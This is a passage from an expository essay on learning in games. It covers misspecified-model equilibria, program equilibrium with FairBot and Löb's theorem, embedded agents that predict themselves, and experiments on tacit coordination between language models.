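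If both know that the arbitrator prefers Ines, they can no longer disagree about how he would rule, and she goes to him. But suppose he wants to rule against whoever started the dispute and can't find out who did. Ines and Marek may each expect to be blamed. Both then stay away, although they know exactly what the arbitrator wants, because they disagree about what he would believe.

In 1993, Fudenberg and Levine gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium. In 2010, Yuichiro Kamada found a counterexample to one of their theorems and proved a corrected version that replaces the original's consistency condition with a stronger one. A corollary of the original theorem still holds. It covers games in which players can always tell who departed from the expected play, which the arbitrator can't do.

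None of this helps the travellers assess the bridge. They can predict what a gatekeeper will do from what he wants, but a bridge has no goals to reason from. They could know the payoffs of everyone in the country, including each other's, and still give the bridge a probability of 0.2.

### When the truth isn't among the possibilities

The travellers consider it possible that the bridge is sound, so one clear test would correct them. A player in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, however, may have ruled out the truth from the start. Bayes' rule then leads her to whichever remaining possibility best fits what she observes.

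Esponda and Pouzo measure the fit by relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let σ(x) be how often the player takes action x, Q(y | x) the true probability that outcome y follows, and Q_θ(y | x) the probability according to a model θ. The misfit of θ is

K(θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)].

The logarithm is positive when the model gives an outcome too low a probability and negative when the probability is too high. Its average is never negative, and is zero only if the model gives the right probabilities for the outcomes of every action the player takes. Actions she never takes have no weight in the average, so the formula does not limit how wrong she can be about them.

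Suppose cattle block the safe road on 30% of days, and a traveller thinks the figure must be either 10% or 40%. The misfit is 0.154 for 10% and 0.022 for 40%. After *t* typical days, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of 40% by *e* to the power of *t* times the difference between the two misfits. After 100 days with 30 blockages, even odds become more than 500,000 to 1, so she is practically certain of the wrong figure.

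Here the traveller's belief doesn't affect what she sees, but in one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples a monopolist's belief does affect what she sees. She has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price brings in more. She doesn't know this, and estimates a demand line, sales = *a* − *b* × price. The true line has *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, but she considers only values of *a* from 33 to 40 and *b* from 3 to 3.5.

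| Demand line | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True line: *a* = 42, *b* = 4 | 68 | 20 |
| Best fit if she always charges 2: *a* = 40, *b* = 3 | 68 | 100 |
| One of the best fits if she always charges 10: *a* = 37, *b* = 3.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Best fit in equilibrium: *a* = 40, *b* = 10/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If she always charges 2, the line that fits her sales makes 10 look better. If she always charges 10, every line that fits makes 2 look better. So she can't settle on either price. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods and 10 in the other, and the best-fitting line then makes the two prices look equally good.

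Unlike the travellers, she never stops experimenting, but it doesn't help her. When she charges 10, she expects to sell 6.7 units and sells 2 on average. She charges 10 so rarely that these errors carry little weight, and any line that reduced them would fit worse at the price of 2.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium. If players keep updating by Bayes' rule and their behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. The proof adds small random changes to the payoffs. If the truth is among the possibilities the players consider, the equilibrium is also self-confirming. For it to be a Nash equilibrium, their observations must also leave only one view of what would follow from each action, including those they never take. The travellers' observations don't do this, because what they see on the safe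 road fits a sound bridge and a broken one equally well.

A wrong model doesn't always lead to worse decisions. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker whose tax rate rises with income thinks that one rate applies to every pound. If she takes that rate to be the average she has paid, she underestimates the tax on an extra pound and works too much. But if she fits a straight line to how her tax bill changes with her income, she gets the tax on the next pound right and works as much as she would if she understood the system.

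### Can wrong models survive competition?

In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, revised 2025), He and Libgober find that whether people with wrong models lose out to people with correct ones depends on how others respond. In their framework, people meet in pairs to play a game, and each person has a model with some free parameters. Everyone adopts the parameters that best fit the data and plays a best response, knowing which model the opponent has. A model then gains or loses followers according to what they actually earn.

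Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober show that a population with the correct model can be open to invasion by a model that resembles the illusion of control, the belief that the outcome depends only on one's own choices. For example, such a mistake can raise a firm's profit in a duopoly. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and its price is 12 minus the total quantity they produce. If both know this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm thinks the price is 6 minus half its own quantity, whatever its rival produces. It then produces 6. A rival that knows the correct formula does best to produce 3, so the price is 3, as the mistaken firm predicted. The mistaken firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9.

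When mistaken firms are rare, they spread because they earn 18, whereas correct firms mostly meet one another and earn 16. But when two mistaken firms meet, each produces 6 and the price falls to zero. In this example, mistaken firms stop spreading once they make up 2/11 of all firms.

The mistaken firm gains because its belief commits it to a large quantity, which leads its rival to produce less. A firm that could credibly promise to produce 6 would gain just as much without any mistake. But if the size of the market varies, the firm's belief has to vary too. Suppose the price starts at 24 instead of 12 in half of all markets. The best commitment in those markets is to produce 12. A firm that rigidly kept its old belief would produce 6 and earn 54, while two correct firms would earn 64 each. Averaged over both kinds of market, the rigid firm earns less than a correct firm, and a mistaken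 firm that estimates the starting price from its own prices earns more than either. He and Libgober identify conditions under which a correct model is vulnerable only to wrong models that learn from data in this way.

He and Libgober also find that players with a wrong model can do worse than those with the correct one while the wrong model is rare, but better once it is common. They then get more of their data from games against each other, and those data can lead them to more profitable beliefs. In another application, some players assume that an opponent behaves the same way at several different stages of a game. He and Libgober find that such players can invade a population with the correct model, and that the two kinds can then coexist.

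These advantages come from how other people react to a person's beliefs. A bridge doesn't react to what a traveller believes about it, so her false belief can't make it stronger.

### Small errors about people can ruin learning about the world

The two travellers who avoided the bridge were wrong about the world but right about each other. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) instead starts from an error about other people. In its model, each member of a large population receives one private signal about the state of the world. From then on, everyone repeatedly chooses between two actions, and after each round sees what one randomly chosen person did. Their choices depend on their tastes as well as their beliefs. Nobody learns from her own payoffs, which may become known only years later.

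If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, almost everyone eventually learns the true state. Frick and colleagues then suppose that everyone has the same slightly wrong idea of how tastes vary and assumes that the others share it. People's only mistake is therefore about the tastes themselves, since they are right about what the others believe about tastes.

Suppose many travellers now choose between the two roads, and dust on the second road may damage their lungs decades later. The second road's safety is a number from 0 to 1. Some travellers take this road however dangerous it is, some never take it, and the rest are cautious to different degrees. If all of them were certain that its safety was *s*, the share taking it would be 0.12 + 0.8*s*. But they all slightly underestimate the number of reckless travellers and slightly overestimate the number of timid ones, so they expect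 the share to be 0.10 + 0.8*s*.

Let the true safety be 0.3, and suppose that after the first day everyone correctly believes this. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that everyone sees the total traffic. The travellers expect 34% of people to take the second road, but 36% do. A safety of 0.325 would explain this, so they raise their estimate to 0.325. They now expect 36%, but 38% take the road, so they raise their estimate again. It rises by 0.025 a day and reaches 1 after 28 days. Everyone is then certain that the road is perfectly safe, and would have reached the same conclusion whatever the truth was. They still expect 90% and see 92%, but their estimate can't rise above 1.

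Frick and colleagues apply this case to fake product recommendations. Consumers could allow for the fake recommendations if they knew how many there were, but if they underestimate the number even slightly, they end up certain that the product is as good as it could be.

People may also think that others are more alike than they really are. Suppose the true share on the second road is 0.10 + 0.8*s* and everyone expects 0.09 + 0.82*s*. An estimate below 0.5 rises each day and an estimate above 0.5 falls, so the travellers end up certain that the safety is 0.5, however safe the road really is. Exactly half of them then take the road, as they all expect. Because they predict each other's behaviour correctly, they see nothing that would correct their beliefs about the tastes or the dust.

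The road's actual safety stops affecting people's estimates of it because it influences the traffic only through what they believe. Each traveller's single private signal soon counts for little against everything she has seen others do. If people were right about each other's tastes, the traffic would match their expectations at any shared estimate of safety, and they would keep the correct one they formed at the start. A slight error about tastes can mean that the traffic matches their expectations at only one estimate, and they end up with that one.

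The general theorem is that for any distribution of tastes and any state, there is an error about tastes, as small as we like, that leaves almost everyone certain of that state whatever the truth is. The theorem doesn't show that every small error has this effect. Frick and colleagues prove that for a wide class of other errors, the possible states fall into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval people end up certain of the same state wherever the truth lies.

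How well these theorems apply to real groups depends partly on whether people keep receiving private signals about the road itself. If they do, they stay close to the truth, and a small error about tastes does only limited damage. The weaker the signals, the smaller the error needed to mislead them badly. A lone observer is much safer. An engineer who measures the dust every day with a slightly faulty instrument will end up only slightly wrong, because the readings depend on the dust and not on what anyone believes.

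It also helps if only a few states are possible. Suppose everyone knows that the road's safety is a multiple of 0.1. In the first example, the travellers who believe it is 0.3 expect to see 34% of people on the road and see 36%. If they believed the next possible value, 0.4, they would expect 42%, which fits worse, so they keep the correct estimate. On a finer scale, a smaller error is enough to set off the drift. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or a consumer agency may therefore have a reason to publish only vague information, because people are less likely to go wrong when they combine it with what they see others do.

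Even a small minority who know the true distribution of tastes will learn the truth if they also know exactly how many of the others are wrong about it. Their behaviour then depends on the actual state, which keeps the others approximately right as long as the others' error is small enough. But if the minority are even slightly wrong about how many people are mistaken, this no longer holds. They can reconcile the traffic with their expectations only if both groups hold the same belief about the road, and the majority's error determines that belief. In the second example, the minority too would become certain that the road's safety is 0.5, although they know exactly how the travellers' tastes vary.

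## Agents that predict themselves along with others

The travellers who judged a road by its traffic had to make sense of each other's choices, but none of them had to predict her own. Two people who predict each other have to predict their own choices too. If Vera wants to know what Hugo will do, and Hugo's choice depends on what he expects her to do, she has to predict his prediction of her, and so on without end, as with Harsanyi's two firms.

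Computer programs make this regress concrete. Suppose Vera and Hugo each write a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects.

| | Hugo's program cooperates | Hugo's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's program cooperates | 3 each | Vera 0, Hugo 5 |
| Vera's program defects | Vera 5, Hugo 0 | 1 each |

Each program can read the other's code before it moves. Vera's program runs Hugo's to predict its move against hers. If Hugo's program works the same way, it starts by running Vera's, which starts by running Hugo's again, and so on without end, so neither program ever moves.

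Cutting off the chain of predictions at some point doesn't help much. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that some learning algorithms account for how other agents learn, but often assume that those agents don't do the same. When two algorithms that make this assumption interact, each is wrong about the other. It is better to reason about the other program without running it, or to treat both players as parts of one system and predict the whole system.

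### Programs that read each other's code

McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 independently described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If Vera submits it, Hugo gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit this program, and the two programs cooperate even though the game is played only once. Economists and computer scientists call this a program equilibrium.

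LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, because it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies. It defects if the other program's code has even one extra space. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of mathematical logic, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

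They prefer a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. (Arithmetic is enough because statements about programs can be coded as statements about whole numbers.) FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects if not. If the axioms are true, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return.

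When two FairBots meet, each finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. This isn't obvious, because it also looks consistent for neither to find a proof and both to defect. Let A be the statement "Vera's FairBot cooperates with Hugo's" and B the statement "Hugo's FairBot cooperates with Vera's".

1. Vera's FairBot cooperates if B is provable. So if B is provable, A is true.
2. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
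3. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so by the first two steps both are true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
4. These steps rely only on how the two programs work, so the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove the conclusion of step 3.
5. Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", they also prove S. Here S is "A and B", so the axioms prove that both programs cooperate.
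6. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem says that the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that they also prove. This is surprising because one would expect them to prove it for every S. To see why the theorem holds, assume that the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some S, and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then S is true". (Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences in arithmetic.) Suppose L is provable. The axioms then prove both L and that L is provable, so they prove S. By the assumption, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true, which is what L states. The axioms can reproduce this argument, so they prove L, and therefore S.

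Neither FairBot simulates the other, so the regress never starts. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, can use different axioms. FairBot as defined has to determine whether a proof exists among infinitely many candidates, but a version that checks only proofs up to some maximum length also cooperates with itself if the maximum is large enough.

LaVictoire and colleagues object that FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 5 by defecting. Their improved version, PrudentBot, requires a second proof before it cooperates. It must prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

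| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot plays | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| FairBot plays | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot plays | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |

LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting a program that cooperates with everyone, though doing so may seem mean. They argue that many things in the world behave like such a program but aren't beings to whom we owe anything. A cold virus, for example, could mutate into something much worse and almost never does, but people don't infect their friends in return.

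FairBot's code doesn't mention the payoffs. If Vera and Hugo have misread the rules, and cooperating actually costs them both money, their programs will still predict each other correctly and cooperate, because the proof is only about what the two programs will do.

### Agents that predict their own moves

Most agents can't read each other's code, so they have to learn about each other from what they see. In Kalai and Lehrer's learning theorem, each player has beliefs about the other players but treats her own strategy as a separate thing she is free to choose. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents decoupled. Their own agents are embedded, which means they treat their own behaviour as part of the world they predict.

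An embedded agent starts with a prior over possible universes. Each universe assigns a probability to every sequence of actions and observations the agent might go through. A universe combines the agent's policy, which determines how the agent acts after any history, with the agent's environment, which may include other agents. The agent updates by Bayes' rule on both its observations and its own actions. Self-prediction is the agent's forecast of its own future actions.

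An agent can be unsure what it is going to do, just as a pupil can know how to do long division without knowing the answer to a sum she hasn't done yet.

Each universe on the agent's list already contains both agents and whatever they predict about each other. The agent can therefore avoid the regress by learning which universes fit the history so far, instead of working through the chain of predictions.

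If the agents are alike, one agent's actions are evidence about the other's. They may be alike because they have a common origin, like two AI agents built on the same model, or because they separately arrived at the same method for solving a problem. Suppose agent 1 thinks its own program is equally likely to cooperate or defect. It also thinks agent 2 has a 1/2 chance of running the same program, and that otherwise agent 2 is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever agent 1 does.

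| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Before it moves, agent 1 gives agent 2 a 1/2 chance of cooperating. Given that it cooperates itself, the chance is 3/4.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the functional similarity in a universe by

log₂ [*w*(universe) / (*w*(policy) × *w*(environment))],

where *w* is the agent's prior. For the universe in which both cooperate, this is the logarithm of 3/8 divided by 1/4, or about 0.58 bits. For a universe in which the moves differ, it is −1 bit. The average, about 0.19 bits, is the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. It is zero if the agent's own policy tells it nothing about the others, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent then behaves just like a decoupled one.

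### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

An embedded best response is a policy that maximises the agent's expected payoff, where the agent works out what will follow from each action by supposing that it has taken it and updating its beliefs accordingly. In a single round, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ_b P(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*),

where *b* is the other agent's action and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the payoff.

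Suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the other making the same move, whichever move that is. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* to it on average. Defecting is worth 1 if the other also defects and 5 if it doesn't, or *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* on average. Cooperating is better if

3*p* > 5 − 4*p*,

which means that *p* must be more than 5/7, or about 0.714. Agent 1 in the example has a *p* of 3/4, so it expects 2.25 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and it cooperates. If it were certain that the other was an exact copy, it would compare 3 with 1. (Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which raise the threshold to 3/4.)

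A decoupled agent assigns the same probability *c* to the other agent cooperating, regardless of its own choice. Its expected payoff is 3*c* if it cooperates and 1 + 4*c* if it defects, so it defects for every value of *c*.

Agents that don't know they are copies can learn it from repeated play. Suppose two copies play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is a copy, and that an unrelated agent would match its move half the time. Because they are in fact copies with the same information, their moves always match, and each match doubles the odds they assign to being copies.

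| Round | Chance that the other is a copy | Chance of matching moves | Both choose to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | defect |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.59 | defect |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.65 | defect |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.74 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on they cooperate, and every further match confirms them in it.

This is a simplified version of an example from Meulemans and colleagues, in which the copies can also fail to cooperate. A long run of mutual defection is equally consistent with the agents being copies and with their being unrelated programs that always defect. Let *m* be each agent's prior probability that a randomly drawn program would defect forever against a defector. With the payoffs in that example, the copies eventually cooperate only if each initially assigns a probability above *m*/(1 + *m*) to the other being a copy. If *m* is 1/4, that threshold is 20%. Below it, they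 defect forever, even though each can predict the other perfectly.

So a lot depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple explanations should make the probability of a copy large, because a description of two identical agents has to describe the agent only once. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes that shorter programs can generate, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But that information may not be enough for cooperation. A universe with a copy in it is far more probable than one with any particular different agent of similar complexity, but there are so many different agents that together they may be more probable than the copy. How much more probable depends on the programming language in which we measure program length.

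### Is a choice evidence?

Many philosophers think the copies should defect even if they are certain that they are copies. According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action by what it would bring about. The copies choose at the same moment in different places, so nothing agent 1 does can change the other's choice. Agent 1 does better by defecting either way, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

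The embedded best response instead follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news if one learned one had taken it. Critics object that an action can be good news without causing a good result. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for liquorice and heart disease. Eating liquorice is then bad news, because it suggests that one has the gene, but giving it up doesn't prevent the disease.

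Defenders can reply that the two cases differ. The gene presumably works by causing a craving, and a person who already knows she has the craving learns nothing more about her heart by giving in to it or resisting it. Agent 1 has no such advance sign of what its program will do, because its decision is what the program does. And if two copies have the same information and use no randomness, they cannot make different moves, so the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0, which the causal argument relies on, cannot happen.

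In his version of this argument, which LaVictoire and colleagues quote, Howard compares the players to two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. The mathematician Anatol Rapoport had made a similar argument in the 1960s.

A causal decision theorist can accept that copies who cooperate end up richer, but she will say that they owe this to the program they were given, and that a copy which defected alone would have been richer still. This argument has gone on for decades. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for siding with evidential theory in their model. It allows a route to cooperation that causal theory rules out, and it suits today's AI models, which estimate what tends to follow an action and don't easily compute the effects of intervening on it. Neither reason is likely to persuade an opponent. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases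 in which causal theory leads people to make plans that they later abandon.

The dispute matters less for someone who designs the agents. If Vera writes one program and knows that two copies of it will meet, her single decision causes both of their moves, so under both theories she should make them cooperate.

### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues adapt Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium to embedded agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and the agent correctly forecasts the whole course of play, including its own moves.

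To choose its best response, an agent that is certain it will cooperate still has to work out what would follow if it defected, but Bayes' rule does not define beliefs conditional on an event with probability zero. The definition therefore also requires beliefs about what would follow from such actions. These must be the limit of what the agent would believe if it gave every action a small positive probability that shrank towards zero.

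In their example of the dilemma between copies, each agent gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, each is certain that if it defects, the other does too. So cooperation is a best response, both agents cooperate, and nothing they see contradicts their beliefs. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium of a single round, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

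But the agent could have divided the small probability differently. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to their shared program defecting this round, and a 1 in 10,000 chance to a hardware fault that makes only its own move go wrong. If it defects, there is about a 91% chance that the other defects too, so defecting is worth about 1.4 and the agent cooperates. With the two figures swapped, that chance is only 9%, defecting is worth about 4.6, and cooperation breaks down. In both cases the agent is almost certain, correctly, that both will cooperate. Its choice depends on whether it would attribute its own defection, which it hardly ever expects, to the shared program or to a hardware fault.

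The convergence theorem says when agents learn to play such an equilibrium. It has four premises:

- The agents repeat the same game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs.
- Each agent's prior satisfies the grain of truth condition for the actual universe, which includes the agent itself.
- After every possible history, the prior gives every action a positive probability.
- Each agent plays an embedded best response to its beliefs.

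Then for any ε above zero, however small, there is a round from which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. (The ε here means that their forecasts are within ε of the true probabilities for every event, while their policies are exact best responses to those forecasts.)

If the agents' beliefs about themselves tell them nothing about the others, the theorem gives the same result as Kalai and Lehrer's. If all the agents also have the same prior over universes, play comes close to what Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents use the same commonly known probabilities to judge what would happen if one of them departed from its policy. Like Aumann's theorem, this result assumes a shared prior.

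### What reflective oracles contribute

Nachbar showed that a player's best response may not be among the strategies the players consider possible. Agents that predict themselves face the same problem with their own policies, because the universe contains those policies. Adding the missing policy to the prior can change the best response again.

AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has this problem. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, but no computer program can carry out AIXI's own reasoning. So when two AIXI agents meet, each is outside what the other considers possible.

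An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. Giving programs access to an oracle usually recreates the prediction problem at a higher level, because the programs become too complex for that oracle to predict. A reflective oracle avoids this problem. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even when the program consults the same oracle.

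The oracle avoids paradoxes of self-prediction because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold *p*. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Matching pennies has a similar solution, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

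Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. One can use such an oracle to define a class of environments that includes AIXI-like agents reasoning about that same class. Meulemans and colleagues extend this to embedded agents. Their class of universes includes every computable universe and the universes in which their own agents meet. The grain of truth condition therefore holds, and the agents' predictions of themselves and each other converge on the truth.

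However, all the agents have to consult the same oracle, so they already share something substantial before they meet. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own overall forecast. Its treatment of programs that never finish is less arbitrary, but it requires all the agents to start from the same prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

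### Which beliefs play can test

Like Kalai and Lehrer's players, embedded agents learn the path of play but may stay wrong about what would happen if one of them left it. For example, after the two copies have settled on cooperating, each may still be wrong about what the other would do if it defected.

| Agent 1's belief | Does play test it? |
|---|---|
| Both agents will cooperate in the next round | Yes, every round |
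| Agent 2 is a copy of agent 1 | Only partly, because more matches also fit an unrelated agent that always cooperates from now on |
| If agent 1 had defected, agent 2 would have defected too | No |
| Agent 1's move causes agent 2's move | No |

The last belief is false, because neither agent's current move affects the other's, but an agent could hold it forever. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent that doesn't model itself but thinks its environment may copy its moves. It learns to cooperate under the same condition as the embedded agent, and from then on both correctly predict every move. The embedded agent treats its choice as evidence of what the other agent does, while the decoupled agent thinks its choice causes it. Further play between such agents would not reveal this difference.

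An engineer could expose the mistake by overriding agent 1's move to make it defect in a single round. Agent 2 would still cooperate, which would refute the belief that the environment copies agent 1. An embedded agent that knew about the override could keep its belief, which was about what would happen if the shared program chose to defect. To test that belief, the engineer would have to change the program and run two copies of the new version.

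There are therefore two correct answers to what the other agent would have done if agent 1 had defected. If their shared program had been different, the other agent would have defected too. If only agent 1's move had been different, the other agent would still have cooperated. Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about which answer should guide a choice.

Agents that also have to learn their payoffs can be wrong about much more. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. For instance, an agent may be sure that any departure from its routine would be a catastrophe. It then keeps to the routine and never tests this belief, like the travellers who avoided the sound bridge. In this setting the equilibrium concept alone rules out almost nothing, and the outcome depends on the agents'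 initial beliefs.

A broad prior gives an agent some reason to explore, but often not enough to overcome a firm belief that exploring will lead to catastrophe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. They leave adapting this method to embedded agents for future work. Nobody should recommend it where some of the feared catastrophes are real.

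### How far this reaches real systems

No computer can run a reflective oracle. Jan Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that a program can estimate some reflective oracle's answers and converge on the right ones, but a user can't tell at any point how close the estimates are. The Solomonoff prior isn't computable either.

Agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead would be closer to those used in practice. They judge everything beyond those steps by forecasting their own behaviour, and researchers hoped that this would gradually turn them into perfect planners. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this can fail for any fixed number of steps, even if the grain of truth condition holds. In their counterexample, the agent's behaviour never becomes a best response to its own beliefs. Agents whose planning horizon keeps growing do converge.

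Proof-based cooperation is easier to build, at least for small programs. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote software that efficiently works out how any two programs of this kind will play against each other. But the method requires code that one can prove things about. A large neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and there is currently no practical way to prove that one network will cooperate with another in a given situation.

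The link between embedded agents and today's AI models is an analogy. Like an embedded agent, a language model acting as an agent predicts a sequence in which its own actions alternate with its observations. It also predicts another agent without simulating it, so it can't get caught in the regress. Meulemans and colleagues add that a model gains no new information by reasoning explicitly through "it expects that I expect", though the extra computation may help an imperfect model predict better. They don't show that a trained network satisfies anything like the grain of truth condition, and the theorem doesn't apply without it.

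Copies of a language model also differ from the copies in the example because they may have different instructions and earlier conversations, and they usually choose their words partly at random. If each copy makes its own independent random draw, an agent's choice is evidence about a copy's choice only while the agent is unsure what their shared program does. Suppose an agent already knows that the program cooperates 90% of the time. Its own move is then no evidence about the copy's move, so it would expect 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, even against an exact copy.

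## Coordination between language models without communication

Suppose two copies of a language model have to name the same city without communicating, and both name Paris. Each may have predicted that the other would choose a famous city. But they may also have matched without predicting each other, because this model usually names Paris when someone asks for a city.

An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by also asking the models the same question without giving them a reason to match. Any agreement in that case comes from similarity. If agreement rises when matching is rewarded, the models are also responding to the incentive. In 1994, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden used this comparison to study people.

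### Free choice, matching and differing

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, applied the design to 16 language models in November 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked about 12 topics, such as cities, colours and positive numbers. In the free-choice version, the model could name any city. In the matching version, it was told that "another LLM" was also choosing and that it would get a reward only if both named the same city. In the differing version, the reward depended on naming different cities. Each model answered each question 50 times per version, in separate conversations. For comparison, 301 people in the United States answered the same questions, each in one version, for a possible bonus of $1.

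The agreement rate is the probability that two independent answers match. If a model names Paris 70% of the time, Tokyo 20% and Rome 10%, two copies of it agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

| Average agreement rate | Free choice | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

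When there is an incentive to match, two copies of a model match 41 percentage points more often than two people do. But the copies are already 44 points ahead without the incentive, so their advantage comes from similarity. The incentive adds 14 points for copies, 16 for different models and 17 for people. This comparison slightly disadvantages the copies, because they already match 58% of the time without the incentive and have less room to improve.

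Models varied widely around these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with itself rose from 61% to 85% when matching was rewarded, while a Claude 4 model's fell from 89% to 79%. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 92% in free choice, 92% when matching was rewarded and 93% when differing was rewarded, so the incentives made almost no difference to it. A test of matching alone would have ranked it as the best coordinator of the 16.

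The best evidence that other models do respond is how their answers changed. When the prompt asked for any positive number, only 5.8% of the models' answers were 1. When the prompt rewarded matching, 78.8% were. The letter *e* was the fifth most common answer when models chose freely, but made up half of all answers when matching was rewarded. Models that were only repeating their habits would not have switched to answers they otherwise gave less often.

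Ballestero and colleagues also had another model classify the models' written reasoning. When the models were rewarded for matching, most of this reasoning was about what the other player would find obvious or which option stood out, whereas when they were rewarded for differing, most of it was about obscure answers. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what produced an answer, but here it is consistent with how the answers changed.

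The comparison with free choice is flawed because the matching and differing prompts include an instruction to "think thoroughly" before answering, and the free-choice prompt doesn't. Some of the 14 points may come from extra thinking. The instruction can't explain why copies agreed 72% of the time when asked to match and 27% when asked to differ, since both prompts contain it.

Most of the models adjust their answers to whether matching or differing is rewarded, but this doesn't show that they predict a particular partner's answer. Books and articles about focal points discuss puzzles like these at length, and a model may have learned from them that 1 is a good answer to a number-matching puzzle. People may also use learned answers, so the models' success shouldn't be dismissed for this reason. But a learned answer may be of little use in an unfamiliar puzzle.

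### Matching choices from a list

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues (2010) had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions for each city. In one version the model chooses freely, in another it guesses what another language model chose, and in a third both models score only if they choose the same option. The main comparison uses seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, released in 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

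Aharon and colleagues multiply the agreement rate by the number of options. Random choice therefore scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

| Average score | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, matching | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
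| Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People gain 0.73 and 0.98 when they try to match, while the models gain between 0.15 and 0.29. As with the open-ended questions, most of the models' agreement already occurs when they choose freely. The table compares models within one family. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of all seven models, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions when they had to guess or match.

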